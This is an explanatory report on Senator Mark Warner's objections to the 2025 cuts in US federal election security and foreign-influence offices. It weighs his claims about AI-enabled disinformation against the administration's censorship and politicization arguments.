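# Mark Warner's criticism of the 2025 cuts to US election security and foreign influence defenses

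## What was cut in 2025, and what the offices had done

In 2025 the second Trump administration closed or cut back four federal operations that dealt with foreign governments' attempts to sway American voters or disrupt elections. In February the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force (FITF). The same month the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helped states secure elections, halted its election work. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. In August the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, announced that it would fold its Foreign Malign Influence Center (FMIC) into other parts of the organization.

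Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has been among the chief critics of these cuts. He served on the Senate Intelligence Committee throughout its inquiry into Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 election, later chaired the committee, and is now its vice chairman, a post held by the senior member of the minority party. He argues that the cuts left the country exposed just as its adversaries took up AI. Whether he is right depends partly on what each office did and how much of that work ended, which varies considerably between offices.

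### Influence and interference

News reports often use "interference" for two different activities. Foreign malign influence means covert or deceptive efforts by a foreign government to shape opinion or politics in another country, for example through fake news sites or staged videos. Election interference means tampering with the voting process, including voter registration, ballots and vote counts. The Foreign Malign Influence Center's *FMI Primer* (2024) reserves "election interference" for efforts to "degrade or disrupt the United States' ability to hold an election". US intelligence found plenty of influence efforts by foreign governments in 2020 and 2022 but, the center noted, no attempt at interference by that definition.

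Warner uses the terms the same way. In October 2026 he and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, discussed a new classified assessment with reporters. They described a busy Russian influence effort but stressed that no country was trying to hack election infrastructure or alter votes (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*).

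CISA mostly guarded against interference, the FBI team and the State Department office worked on influence, and the ODNI center pulled together intelligence on both. Losing CISA's help could make a county's voter database easier to break into, while losing the other three makes it more likely that no one in government will tell the public who is behind a foreign propaganda campaign.

### One fake video, from detection to warning

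A case from the last weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign shows how the offices worked together. On Thursday, October 24, a video appeared on X of someone sorting through what looked like mail ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up the ones for Donald Trump and leaving the ones for Kamala Harris intact. Several linked accounts posted it at around 3 p.m., according to *US intelligence assesses Russian operatives behind fake video* (Perez, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2024).

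Local people reacted first. Residents complained, the police chief of a small borough telephoned, and the district attorney, Jennifer Schorn, came out of a pretrial conference to find the calls piling up. The Associated Press account in WHYY's *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed* (2024) lists the signs that the video was fake. Pennsylvania law forbids officials to start processing mail ballots before 7 a.m. on Election Day. The envelopes were the wrong green and too glossy, and none had a voter's return address. Local officials exposed the fake within three hours. The county's Republican committee issued its own denial because it worried that the video would discourage its voters from voting by mail. Bucks County's Board of Elections said in *Board of Elections Issues Bipartisan Statement on Fake Ballot Video* (2024) that it had reported the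 video to state authorities and the FBI.

The county could show that the ballots were false but not who had made them. Darren Linvill, who studies Russian disinformation at Clemson University, connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russian network his team had tracked since August 2023. The video matched the network's style and had first appeared on an account that had launched earlier Storm-1516 stories.

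For the government to say the same thing publicly, officials had a procedure to follow, and FMIC ran it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. When signs of a foreign operation come in, the center convenes a Credibility Assessment Group, a panel from the intelligence agencies that evaluates the evidence.
2. The panel may pass its assessment to an Experts Group of senior officials from CISA and departments such as State, Defense and Justice, who consider whether to recommend telling the public.
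3. If they do recommend it, the director of national intelligence calls together a Leaders Group of cabinet secretaries and agency heads, or their deputies, to settle whether to issue a warning, what it contains and when it goes out.

ODNI's outline of the process lists some of the considerations, including the protection of intelligence sources and whether a warning would make the operation less effective.

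On Friday, October 25, a day after the video appeared, ODNI, the FBI and CISA issued a joint statement. ODNI (2024) and its partners wrote that "Russian actors manufactured and amplified" the video, and that they expected more such material before the vote and in the weeks and months after it. The two-paragraph statement contains nothing about which of the groups had met, so it is hard to tell how much of the formal procedure officials completed that day. The agencies acknowledged that local officials had already debunked the video, but they added an attribution backed by intelligence that no county has.

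ODNI (2024) and the other two agencies issued two more public statements before the election. On November 1 they blamed Russian actors for a video of supposed Haitians voting illegally in Georgia, and on November 4 they warned of further operations, mainly Russian. CNN reported in January 2026 that hackers from the military's Cyber Command had also secretly targeted the servers and key personnel of at least two Russian companies that were producing fake news stories for voters in six swing states. One source said the operation slowed the companies down, but they kept producing stories through Election Day.

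### The Foreign Influence Task Force

The FBI created the task force in autumn 2017, a year after the scale of Russian hacking and propaganda surprised its agents. Its staff of about 30 worked on foreign influence operations and gave Facebook and Twitter intelligence about what foreign spies were doing on their platforms, which the companies could choose whether to act on.

Before the 2024 vote, the task force and CISA were already keeping more distance from technology companies. DiResta and Jurecic (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of America's Response to Foreign Election Meddling*, describe how lawsuits over officials' contacts with social media companies, such as *Murthy v. Missouri*, led the government to stop talking to platforms even about hostile foreign actors. A comparison between 2020 and 2026 therefore exaggerates how much was lost through the 2025 decision alone.

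Attorney General Pam Bondi ended the task force on February 5, 2025, in one sentence on the fourth page of the Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025). Bondi wrote that the task force "shall be disbanded" to "free resources to address more pressing priorities" and "end risks of further weaponization ...". The memo was one of 14 that she issued that day, NBC Connecticut reported. It has no plan for handing over the task force's cases.

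The memo's next sentence may matter more, because it limits the charges every federal prosecutor can bring, whereas the FBI can reassign 30 people and still have them do much the same work. Bondi restricted criminal charges under two laws to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". One is the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a 1938 law that requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register and disclose it. The other is 18 U.S.C. § 951, a related criminal statute on agents of foreign governments. She told the unit responsible to concentrate on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance. The Justice Department had increasingly used these laws to expose the people behind influence campaigns.

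The FBI told CNN that its Counterintelligence Division and field offices still investigate foreign influence, including any attempt to interfere in elections. Current and former officials thought the memo would discourage agents from taking up a case about Russian influence on an election.

### CISA and the election offices

Federal help for election offices goes back to January 6, 2017, two weeks before Barack Obama left office, when the Department of Homeland Security classed election systems as critical infrastructure. Russian actors had been scanning state systems and trying to get into them. The designation gave election officials access to the kind of cybersecurity help the department gives other sectors. In November 2018, Congress passed and Trump signed a law creating CISA to provide that help.

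Election offices could choose whether to accept CISA's help. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that opposes the cuts, described that help to House Democrats in April 2026. According to *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026), CISA scanned networks for weaknesses, briefed officials on threats, trained them and helped them respond to attacks. In 2023 and 2024 its staff carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and more than 1,300 physical security assessments for local jurisdictions, according to figures Norden took from CISA's annual review. For every federal election from 2018 through 2024, the agency also ran a war room, where it exchanged intelligence with state and local officials and updated reporters every few hours, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*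 (2026).

CISA also paid for the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC). Local officials in thousands of jurisdictions run American elections, and a county clerk would not ordinarily learn of a recent intrusion attempt in another state. The center's monitoring services protected individual systems and let all its members see patterns across the country.

A smaller part of CISA's work dealt with false claims about voting. In 2020 it ran a "Rumor Control" website to answer them. During Trump's first term, it also flagged false posts about voting to social media companies, at the urging of election officials from both parties. Trump's allies called this work censorship.

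In February 2025 CISA put the employees who worked on countering foreign influence on leave, along with a team of 10 regional election security advisers, and paused its election security work while it reviewed its past work in that area. DiResta and Jurecic cite a Politico report that at least one of the people on leave had only ever protected election systems from cyberattack, so the cut went beyond the flagging of posts. The department also stopped funding EI-ISAC, and later a sister network that serves state and local governments in general. That network now sells memberships, and at least 13 states had bought one by April 2026.

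CISA went from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 in early 2026, a fall of about 28 percent. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* (2026) gives a loss of roughly 1,000 people and more than a third of the workforce, but 1,000 out of 3,300 is about 30 percent. The total is a poor measure of the damage to elections, though critics sometimes use it as one, because most of the agency's staff worked on other things, such as federal networks and other infrastructure. The election specialists were a much smaller group, and Norden testified that the experts who had managed the election work in 2024 had all lost their jobs or gone on leave.

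CISA spokespeople told CNN that election offices, like other sectors, could still get some of the agency's cybersecurity services. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* that the agency had renewed part of its support by late September 2026, but some election officials thought this was too late for the midterms. Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day. On the eve of the vote, the New York Times expected CISA to be "largely absent". Trump's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from the agency, which could mean 900 more layoffs, according to Clark and Mannix (2026) in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*.

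### The Global Engagement Center and its successor

The State Department's Global Engagement Center (GEC) first countered the Islamic State group on social media. In 2016 Congress, with support from both parties, gave it the wider job of countering foreign propaganda and disinformation directed at US national security interests. Before the 2024 election it published a large batch of US intelligence on Russian meddling. By then, House Republicans and Elon Musk were regularly accusing it of censorship.

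The GEC shut down in December 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, because Congress did not renew its funding. The State Department kept a smaller successor, R/FIMI, named for its work on foreign information manipulation and interference. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office on April 16, 2025. Later accounts tend to treat the two closures as one. In an August 2025 fact sheet, for instance, ODNI credited Trump and Rubio, "in conjunction with Congress", with shutting down the GEC itself. Congress was responsible for the larger loss, though the pressure for it came largely from Trump's allies.

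### The Foreign Malign Influence Center

Congress established FMIC on December 20, 2019, during Trump's first term, and ODNI activated it on September 23, 2022, under Biden. Press reports often describe it as a creation of the Biden administration. By law it was the government's primary organization for analyzing and integrating intelligence on foreign malign influence. It had to give Congress warnings and a yearly report, and it also ran the notification procedure used for public warnings like the one about Bucks County.

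On August 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced a reorganization of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Her office put the savings from the whole plan at more than $700 million a year and the savings from the Foreign Malign Influence Center (FMIC) at $7 million or more, about one percent of the total. ODNI called the center redundant and said its core functions would move to the National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, and to Mission Integration, a coordinating branch.

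Whether that amounts to a closure is disputed. ODNI uses the word "refocused" in its list of accomplishments. AP's *Gabbard slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million* (2025) quotes Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, as saying that Gabbard was ending the center "in all but name". The law may explain some of the careful wording, because it did not yet allow the director to terminate the center in August 2025. It allows termination on December 31, 2028, more than three years later, after the director notifies Congress that other parts of the intelligence community have the capacity and the intent to take over the center's functions.

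Other offices took on some of the functions. Before the 2026 midterms, Gabbard assigned Dave Mastro of the National Intelligence Council and James Cangialosi of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to share the duties of election threats executive, a coordinating post from Trump's first term. According to The Record's sources, the two told congressional aides that ODNI would keep using the existing procedure for notifying the public about foreign operations.

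## Warner's objections and his argument about AI

Warner argued against the cuts mostly in letters and speeches that had another main subject. Most of his 2025 criticism is in a March letter to Attorney General Bondi, a September letter to Gabbard and a November speech on the Senate floor. AI comes up only in a quotation in the speech.

### The 2025 letters and speech

On March 19, 2025, six weeks after Bondi disbanded the FITF, Warner and 30 other senators wrote to urge her to keep the Election Threats Task Force, a Justice Department team that investigates threats of violence against election officials. The Office of Senator Mark Warner published the letter in *Warner, Colleagues Push to Save Task Force Combating Threats to Election Officials* (2025). In its one paragraph on the cuts to foreign influence work, the senators wrote that the administration had greatly weakened the government's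 ability to fight election interference. They cited the end of the FITF, the freeze on CISA's election work, and the dozens of CISA officials who had lost their jobs or gone on leave. They gave Bondi until March 31 to explain her plans for the Election Threats Task Force, including how it would take in work that CISA and the FITF used to lead, but did not ask her to bring the FITF back.

Warner did not mention FMIC in his statement on August 20, the day Gabbard announced the reorganization of ODNI. He agreed that ODNI needed "thoughtful reform" but had no confidence in Gabbard to carry it out, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair on Director Gabbard's Plan* (2025).

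He was more specific in a September 15 letter to Gabbard, sent jointly with Alex Padilla, the senior Democrat on the Senate Rules Committee. The Office of Senator Mark Warner released it as *Warner, Padilla Demand Urgent Briefing on Foreign Election Threats From Gabbard* (2025). The senators' most serious concern was that Gabbard "may have directed" the intelligence agencies to stop reporting on foreign threats to elections. They offered no direct evidence of such an order, though they noted that she had not released a declassified assessment of the 2024 election.

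The two senators also challenged Gabbard's claims about voting machines. In April she had told a cabinet meeting she had evidence that hackers could exploit electronic voting systems to change results. In July she said on a podcast that CISA had known of weaknesses in the machines and kept quiet. Warner and Padilla found these claims "puzzling" from an administration that was dismantling CISA's election security work. They asked for a briefing before October 10 on foreign influence and cyber threats, with an update on plans to protect the November 2025 state elections and the 2026 midterms. They wrote that election security programs were also being dismantled at FMIC, and that Gabbard had reportedly begun a review of the center's work. They did not mention that ODNI had announced the month before that other offices would take over the center's functions.

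The November 20 speech was the second in a series on the politicization of intelligence. Most of it was about the FBI. Warner said the administration had forced out thousands of agents and moved 25 to 45 percent of those working on counterterrorism, espionage, cyber and similar cases to immigration enforcement. *On Senate Floor, Warner Sounds Alarm on Political Purge of FBI* (2025), the text published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner, covers election defenses near the end. There Warner listed the disbanded FITF, a shrunken CISA and a Cyber Command without a permanent commander. He then quoted intelligence findings on China, Russia and Iran and called on senators to defend the agencies, but did not ask for any particular office to be reopened.

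Warner's 2025 record centers on the FBI, CISA and ODNI. When Rubio closed the State Department's counter-disinformation office in April, other Democrats objected that the closure ceded the information space to Russia and China, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. Warner appears to have made no public statement about it. *Senator Warner* (2025), his office's list of his actions against the administration up to July 2, has no entry on the closure. His closest remark came on July 17, when he said that Trump had destroyed 75 years of American soft power, but he was talking about cuts to foreign aid and public broadcasting, according to ALXnow's *Warner* (2025).

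### How the argument fits together

Warner's statements from 2024 to 2026 add up to an argument about AI and the cuts, though he does not set it out in one place:

1. Foreign governments routinely run influence campaigns against American voters. Warner argues this directly. In July 2026 his office sent reporters a memo, *Election Security Claims*, that goes through the official findings on every federal election from 2016 to 2024.
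2. AI makes these campaigns cheaper and more convincing. In 2025 Warner relied on a quotation for this, and it covers only part of the claim. His own warnings about AI date from 2024.
3. States cannot gather the intelligence they need to defend themselves. Warner argues this directly in a May 2026 letter to Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin.
4. The offices that the administration closed or cut used to detect foreign campaigns and warn people about them. Warner argues this directly too, and the July memo lists the 2024 warnings, including the one about the Bucks County video.
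5. The country is therefore more exposed. This is Warner's conclusion, and he offers no measure of how much more.

The quotation about AI comes from the 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, the intelligence community's yearly public report on threats to the United States. Warner read its forecast that China would probably feel emboldened to use malign influence more often, "particularly as it fields AI to improve its capabilities". That forecast doesn't cover cost or whether voters find AI-made material more believable. He also read that Russia's influence work would grow in sophistication and volume and that Iran was a serious threat to American networks, but those lines don't mention AI. The full report goes somewhat further, since CNN summarized it as a warning that foreign powers would use AI to help target American voters with disinformation.

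The assessment was useful for Warner to quote because Gabbard's own office had published it. He could not do the same a year later, because the 2026 edition did not address foreign threats to elections (Nextgov, *Annual intelligence assessment doesn't address foreign threats to US elections*, 2026). Warner said this was the first such omission since 2017. Gabbard told senators that the agencies had identified no foreign threat to the midterms (Zengerle, Chiacu and Landay, *Top US spy says no foreign threats to November elections*, 2026).

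Warner himself had made the claim about AI more strongly in 2024. That February, he told a cybersecurity conference that Russia's 2016 campaign would look like "child's play" next to what was coming, largely because AI increased the scale and speed of such operations (CyberScoop, *Sen. Warner*, 2024). In June, he said AI programs could quickly produce images, audio and video that were hard to tell from the real thing (AP, *Intelligence chairman says US may be less prepared for election threats*, 2024).

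These older warnings complicate the claim that the 2025 cuts created the problem. In early 2024, when all the offices were still open, Warner already thought the country was less prepared than it had been in 2020. He blamed AI, better Russian and Chinese tactics, technology companies that had relaxed their rules, and Biden administration lawyers whom he called "way too cautious". He said the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies had not spoken to the platforms about election interference since July 2023. By July 2024 he was happier. In the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Statement of Senate Intelligence Chairman Mark R. Warner on Threat Landscape Briefing* (2024), he applauded the agencies for starting regular public updates on foreign influence. His statements are consistent with a decline that began before Trump returned to office, a partial recovery during the 2024 campaign, and then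 the cuts.

Warner's argument about AI also assumes that the closed offices could do something about more and better fakes that nobody else could. The Bucks County case suggests how this might work. Local officials recognized that fake partly from flaws in the envelopes. A better fake would have fewer flaws, so a county would depend more on intelligence about who had made it. Warner does not make this connection in the November speech, where the quotation about AI follows the list of cuts.

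### The credit to Trump's first term

Warner often points out that several of the defenses date from Trump's first term. In the November speech he called the 2020 election one of the most secure in history and largely credited the first Trump administration's steps to protect critical infrastructure. He told CNN in January 2026 that the procedures and tools from that period had helped the country avoid a disaster. Tim Haugh, the general whom Trump fired as head of Cyber Command and the National Security Agency in April 2025, told CNN that the first administration's direct guidance had driven the work. In early 2026 Warner and Jim Himes reminded Gabbard that FMIC originated in a bipartisan 2019 law and that the FITF dated from Trump's first term, in *Top Intelligence Committee Democrats Demand Answers on Gabbard's Presence in Fulton County*, a release from Warner's office.

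This makes it harder to dismiss the offices as a Democratic project. Warner had made the same point before the cuts. In February 2024, when a Democrat was president, he said that Trump's officials had been "better geared" for the job in 2020.

The 2020 election is less useful as evidence that the closed offices worked. It was secure against interference, which mainly supports the case for CISA's work with election offices. Russia and Iran both ran influence operations that year, as Warner's own memo points out, even though the FITF was in place. FMIC did not open until 2022, so it played no part in 2020.

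### "More than one-third of CISA"

Warner said in the November speech that the administration had fired more than one-third of CISA's staff. That overstates the loss, which was about 28 percent by early 2026, and most of those who left were not fired. Of the roughly 1,000 people who had left by June 2025, about 600 took a second buyout offer and about 174 had accepted an earlier one, according to Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025).

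Warner was repeating a fraction that was common in the press. Utility Dive wrote in January 2026 that CISA had lost more than one-third of its workforce, though its own count of at least 998 departures and transfers falls short of that. Warner's office has since written "over a third" in the May 2026 letter to Mullin and "nearly one-third" in a June release, which is closer. The error barely weakens his argument about elections, which depends on the loss of the election specialists, not on the agency's total losses.

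### From foreign threats to a pretext at home

In January 2026 Warner was still mainly worried about attacks from abroad. He told CNN that the country was entering the election cycle "with our guard down". He began to warn of a different danger after the FBI searched an election center in Fulton County, Georgia, that same month and seized ballots and voting records from 2020. Gabbard was present at the search.

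He raised both at the Senate's annual threats hearing on March 18, in an opening statement that appears in Blue Virginia's *Sen. Mark Warner Discusses "serious concerns about the erosion of safeguards"*. He said Gabbard had eliminated FMIC and had no designated official coordinating the response to election threats. She gave two officials that job before the midterms. The committee had asked for months for legally required briefings on foreign threats to the midterms and had received no response. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that access improved later, under Gabbard's successor Jay Clayton. Warner also told the hearing that Gabbard's presence in Fulton County suggested an effort to give the president a pretext for seizing control of the elections. Gabbard denied taking part in a law enforcement activity.

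Less than two weeks later, Warner wrote in a New York Times essay, *Trump Is Trying to Override Our Voting System* (2026), that foreign interference was "no longer the most pressing danger to our elections" and that the greatest threat came from inside the government. He cited a Washington Post report that Trump's allies had circulated a draft executive order. The order would declare a national emergency over false claims of foreign interference in 2020 and use emergency powers to bar mail ballots and make Americans register again with proof of citizenship. Warner argued that officials could make a threat look much larger than it was by releasing fragments of real intelligence reports without the caveats.

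Warner still objected to the cuts, but he now also had to warn against misuse of CISA. In his May 6 letter to Mullin, included in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Ahead of Midterm Elections, Warner Presses DHS* (2026), he wrote that it was "impossible for states to independently obtain" intelligence and expertise at the scale and speed they needed. CISA should help them, he argued, but it must not take part in any attempt to "nationalize" elections or let anyone use its work to limit the states' authority. He objected that the department's 2027 budget would cut 14 election security employees and all funding for CISA's election security program. He also asked Mullin for a count of the staff working only on elections, a list of every training and briefing since January 2025, and CISA's unpublished review of its election work, completed in March 2025.

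Warner's June 16 letter to CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, is about the agency as a whole. Warner complained that five of its ten regional directors were serving only in an acting capacity, and he asked whether CISA had studied what it could no longer do. Although the letter doesn't mention AI, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026) introduces it with his concern about adversaries and criminals who have AI-enabled tools. That concern is about the hacking of water systems and other infrastructure, and has little to do with fake videos.

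By the summer, Warner was warning the public that foreign governments target American elections, and that a president might cite that threat to take the elections over. Making the foreign threat sound more alarming helps anyone who wants to declare an emergency, but reassuring voters that their ballots are safe weakens his complaint about the cuts.

Warner's answer, in the July memo, is to distinguish influence from interference. His office wrote that foreign governments try to influence voters, but that none has altered vote totals or hacked machines to change a result, and that this would be very hard to do unnoticed because elections are spread across more than 8,000 jurisdictions. A fake video from Moscow would therefore justify telling people where it came from, but not seizing voting machines. Warner told Mullin that state and local officials, with CISA's help, were responsible for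 the elections' good security record. On that view, the vote can be safe today and still become less safe without CISA's help.

This is consistent, though Warner has not always distinguished "interference" from "influence". In the November 2025 speech he described the FITF as a team that shared information about "foreign interference in our elections", when most of its work was on influence. It is harder to reconcile his call for the intelligence agencies to resume public warnings with his advice that people be skeptical of what this administration says about foreign interference. His answer is to ask for the evidence. In October 2026, he told Virginians that their elections were secure and urged the administration to declassify any proof of foreign interference (Belmore, *Warner says Virginia's elections are secure, warns Trump could use intelligence claims*, 2026). Warner was running for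 reelection at the time. He and Himes also asked Clayton and the CIA director to be reachable by phone on Election Day, so that the two lawmakers could check any claim the president made (CBS News, *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react if Trump alleges*, 2026).

### What Warner wants done

Warner's most concrete proposal, the Guaranteeing Universal Access to Cybersecurity Act, would restore federal money for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, EI-ISAC's sister network for state and local governments generally. His office's description of the bill does not include EI-ISAC. He also wrote to every governor with steps they could take themselves, and told Andersen that CISA's new hiring was welcome but looked insufficient.

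The July memo returns to the election recommendations that the Senate Intelligence Committee made after its bipartisan investigation of 2016. These would keep states in charge and have the federal government share intelligence with them faster, speed up security clearances for their officials, expand cybersecurity help and strengthen defenses against foreign influence. Pope (2026) reported in *Warner calls for declassification of election threats weeks before midterms* that Warner asked in October for more federal support for local officials along with the declassification. In the March essay, he proposed guarding against a federal takeover of elections by having Congress investigate how officials use their national security powers, lawyers go to court quickly, and former intelligence officials speak up if they see someone distorting intelligence.

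None of these measures deals specifically with AI. In February 2024, Warner wanted new laws on the misuse of AI in elections and public markets to give Biden's executive order on AI "a little more juice", according to MeriTalk (2024). The remedies he has proposed since the cuts would mostly restore the federal help that states had before 2025.

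## The case for the cuts, and Warner's replies

The administration and its supporters defended the cuts on grounds of censorship, political bias and duplication. They often combined these arguments, but each would justify a different remedy. If officials pushed social media companies to take down lawful posts, Congress or the president could restrict contact with the companies. If an office had grown too large or strayed from its purpose, it could lose staff and duties. Closing it altogether is justified only if someone else already does the work or nobody can trust the office to stay within limits.

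### Censorship

When Rubio closed R/FIMI in April 2025, he said that the former GEC had spent millions of dollars to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". KSL reported that his statement included no details of how it did so. Texas and two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, made a more specific accusation in a lawsuit filed in December 2023. They alleged that the State Department, through two organizations with GEC grants or contracts, had funded technology that could "render disfavored press outlets unprofitable". NCLA (2025), a legal group acting for the outlets, said after Rubio's announcement that its clients were still suffering from "blacklisting and demonetization". The harm they describe is lost income, so rules about contact with platforms would not fix it, but a ban on such grants might.

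Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the GEC "an un-American assault on free speech". He promised that Congress would enact permanent First Amendment safeguards for the State Department, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025).

The evidence about CISA is much more detailed. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, released the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship* in September 2025. It describes a practice called switchboarding. In 2020, state and local election officials could send CISA posts they thought were false, and CISA passed them to the platforms. In one exchange, a Maryland election official emailed a few tweets about mail-in ballots to Brian Scully, who led the CISA team. Scully forwarded them to Twitter, which later replied that it had acted against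 them for breaking its rules.

Scully testified that the platforms made these decisions under their own policies. But he acknowledged that the platforms would not have moderated the posts if no one had pointed them out, and that his team did not check whether a post came from abroad. Researchers who worked with CISA thought that most false claims about the 2020 vote were domestic. So an agency that Congress had created to protect infrastructure was asking private companies to look at what Americans wrote about their own elections. Committee staff repeatedly asked the Department of Homeland Security which law authorized this, and the department never cited one. Two national associations of state election officials also advised CISA to stop this work because so much of the material was domestic.

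That is a serious complaint, but the report's subtitle blames only the Biden administration, and the switchboarding before the 2020 election happened under Trump. Under Biden, CISA openly widened the team's work to cover domestic claims, then stopped switchboarding in 2022 because, Scully said, it took up too many resources. Outside groups that had worked with CISA continued the work through that year's midterms. One of them was the nonprofit that ran EI-ISAC, which may help explain why that threat-sharing service lost its federal money.

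Cruz's committee recommended laws to make agencies' contacts with companies more transparent, restrict officials' influence over content moderation, let platforms report pressure, and stop federal AI programs from curtailing speech. It did not call for closures in the report's summary.

The main court test was *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials for pressuring platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Lower courts ordered officials to stop. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order by six votes to three because the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of injury that would give them standing, the right to bring the case in federal court. To win an order about future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them because of a government defendant's actions.

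Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority in *Murthy* did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment, so neither side can fairly claim the ruling as a vindication. The majority accepted that the government had played a role in at least some moderation decisions, but found that platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgment. Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, had faced restrictions over election posts but offered no evidence that his injuries were likely traceable to the FBI or CISA. The three dissenters thought officials had violated the First Amendment, and called the conduct "blatantly unconstitutional", according to the Louisiana Attorney General's Office.

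The case ended in a settlement in March 2026. The *Consent Decree*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, bars CISA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Surgeon General from threatening to punish social media companies for leaving up protected speech, and from directing or vetoing moderation decisions. The terms last 10 years but cover only the plaintiffs' posts on five platforms. Judge Terry Doughty approved them, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*.

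Supporters have made too much of this settlement. Senator Eric Schmitt, who brought the case as Missouri's attorney general, announced that it "concludes" that the government censored Americans (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case*, 2026). But the parties agreed that the settlement is not an admission of fact or law except where its text says so. By then the defendants largely agreed with the plaintiffs. The decree opens with Trump's words about censorship, and two of the original plaintiffs had left the case to take jobs in the administration. In May the Justice Department (2026) settled a similar suit, *Berenson v. Biden*, while it was on appeal, but neither settlement resolves the question that the Supreme Court left open.

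The decree is more useful for showing what remedy the administration itself found sufficient. It expressly lets the three agencies give companies information that they "are free to use as they wish". The FBI and its defenders describe the FITF's tips to Facebook and Twitter in the same way. The decree does not restrict the FBI, but if voluntary tips are acceptable from CISA, it is hard to see why they would require closing a team at the FBI.

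Warner made the same distinction between tips and threats when he answered Cruz's report on September 29, 2025. In *Warner Responds to Partisan Attack on CISA* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), he contrasted Biden officials' "good faith efforts to tip social media platforms to foreign influence campaigns" with "sustained and coercive efforts" by Trump, Vice President JD Vance and Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). He also called the report a "cynical effort to distract" from the administration's own attacks on free speech.

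This is a weak reply to Cruz. Warner defended tips about foreign campaigns, while the committee's main evidence concerned posts that CISA forwarded without knowing whether they were foreign. The charge of distraction also doesn't fit Cruz well, because he had attacked Carr that same month for threatening ABC's license over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *How a Government Agency You've Never Heard of Censored Everyday Americans*. Cruz also named the FCC alongside CISA when he released the report.

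Warner had a better answer in 2024. In January he filed a brief in *Murthy* arguing that the government and the companies hold different information about foreign campaigns and need to combine it voluntarily (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Ahead of 2024 Election, Intel Committee Chairman Warner Urges Supreme Court*, 2024). At a hearing that September he agreed with Rubio, then the committee's senior Republican, that Americans can say whatever they want "no matter how crazy". But he saw "a difference when foreign intelligence services cherry-pick and amplify it", TechYes reported. That distinction would rule out much of CISA's switchboarding and allow the FITF's tips about foreign accounts. It is harder to apply when a foreign service spreads a real American's post. Officials could tell platforms about the fake accounts spreading it without asking them to act on the original, but someone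 would have to tell the fake accounts from the real ones.

The censorship case against FMIC is weaker. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* connects the center to Twitter's suppression of a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop in October 2020, alleging that FMIC's predecessor, the Election Threats Executive, had coordinated with Twitter and other companies on their responses. Twitter suppressed the story during Trump's first term, almost two years before FMIC opened. ODNI also alleged, without providing supporting documents, a multi-year relationship with social media companies that "may have been used" to weaponize intelligence. Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, a critical analysis of the closure, counters that FMIC never recommended censoring particular sources or told people what to believe.

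### Politicization and mission drift

Bondi cited "weaponization" when she disbanded the FITF but did not give an example. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, called the team "highly politicized" and its removal the "right move", according to an AP story in Florida Politics. Trump's transition team came closer to making an argument. In a planning document reviewed by CNN, it complained of "meddling in US politics by US intelligence agencies" and suggested that the Justice Department and FBI rethink how they tell the public about threats, for instance when they announce indictments of foreign hackers.

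This argument has some merit. An official finding that Moscow prefers one candidate gives the other a line of attack, and CNN noted that Democrats have often exaggerated the findings about 2016 to attack Trump. Someone worried about this could reasonably want stricter rules on what officials announce near an election and who approves it.

It is much harder to show that the offices worked against Trump. Just Security pointed out that in 2024 FMIC took care to explain that Iran wanted to undermine his candidacy. An FBI investigation that year led to charges against three Iranians for hacking his campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general had recommended in July 2024 that the department do more about foreign influence. DiResta and Jurecic argued that if the staff were the problem, the administration could have hired its own people.

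Warner replies that several of the defenses date from Trump's first term. He also accuses Gabbard of politicizing intelligence herself. On the day she announced ODNI's reorganization, he complained that she had revoked career officials' security clearances the day before. That may be a good reason to distrust her plans, but it does not show whether the old offices had been fair.

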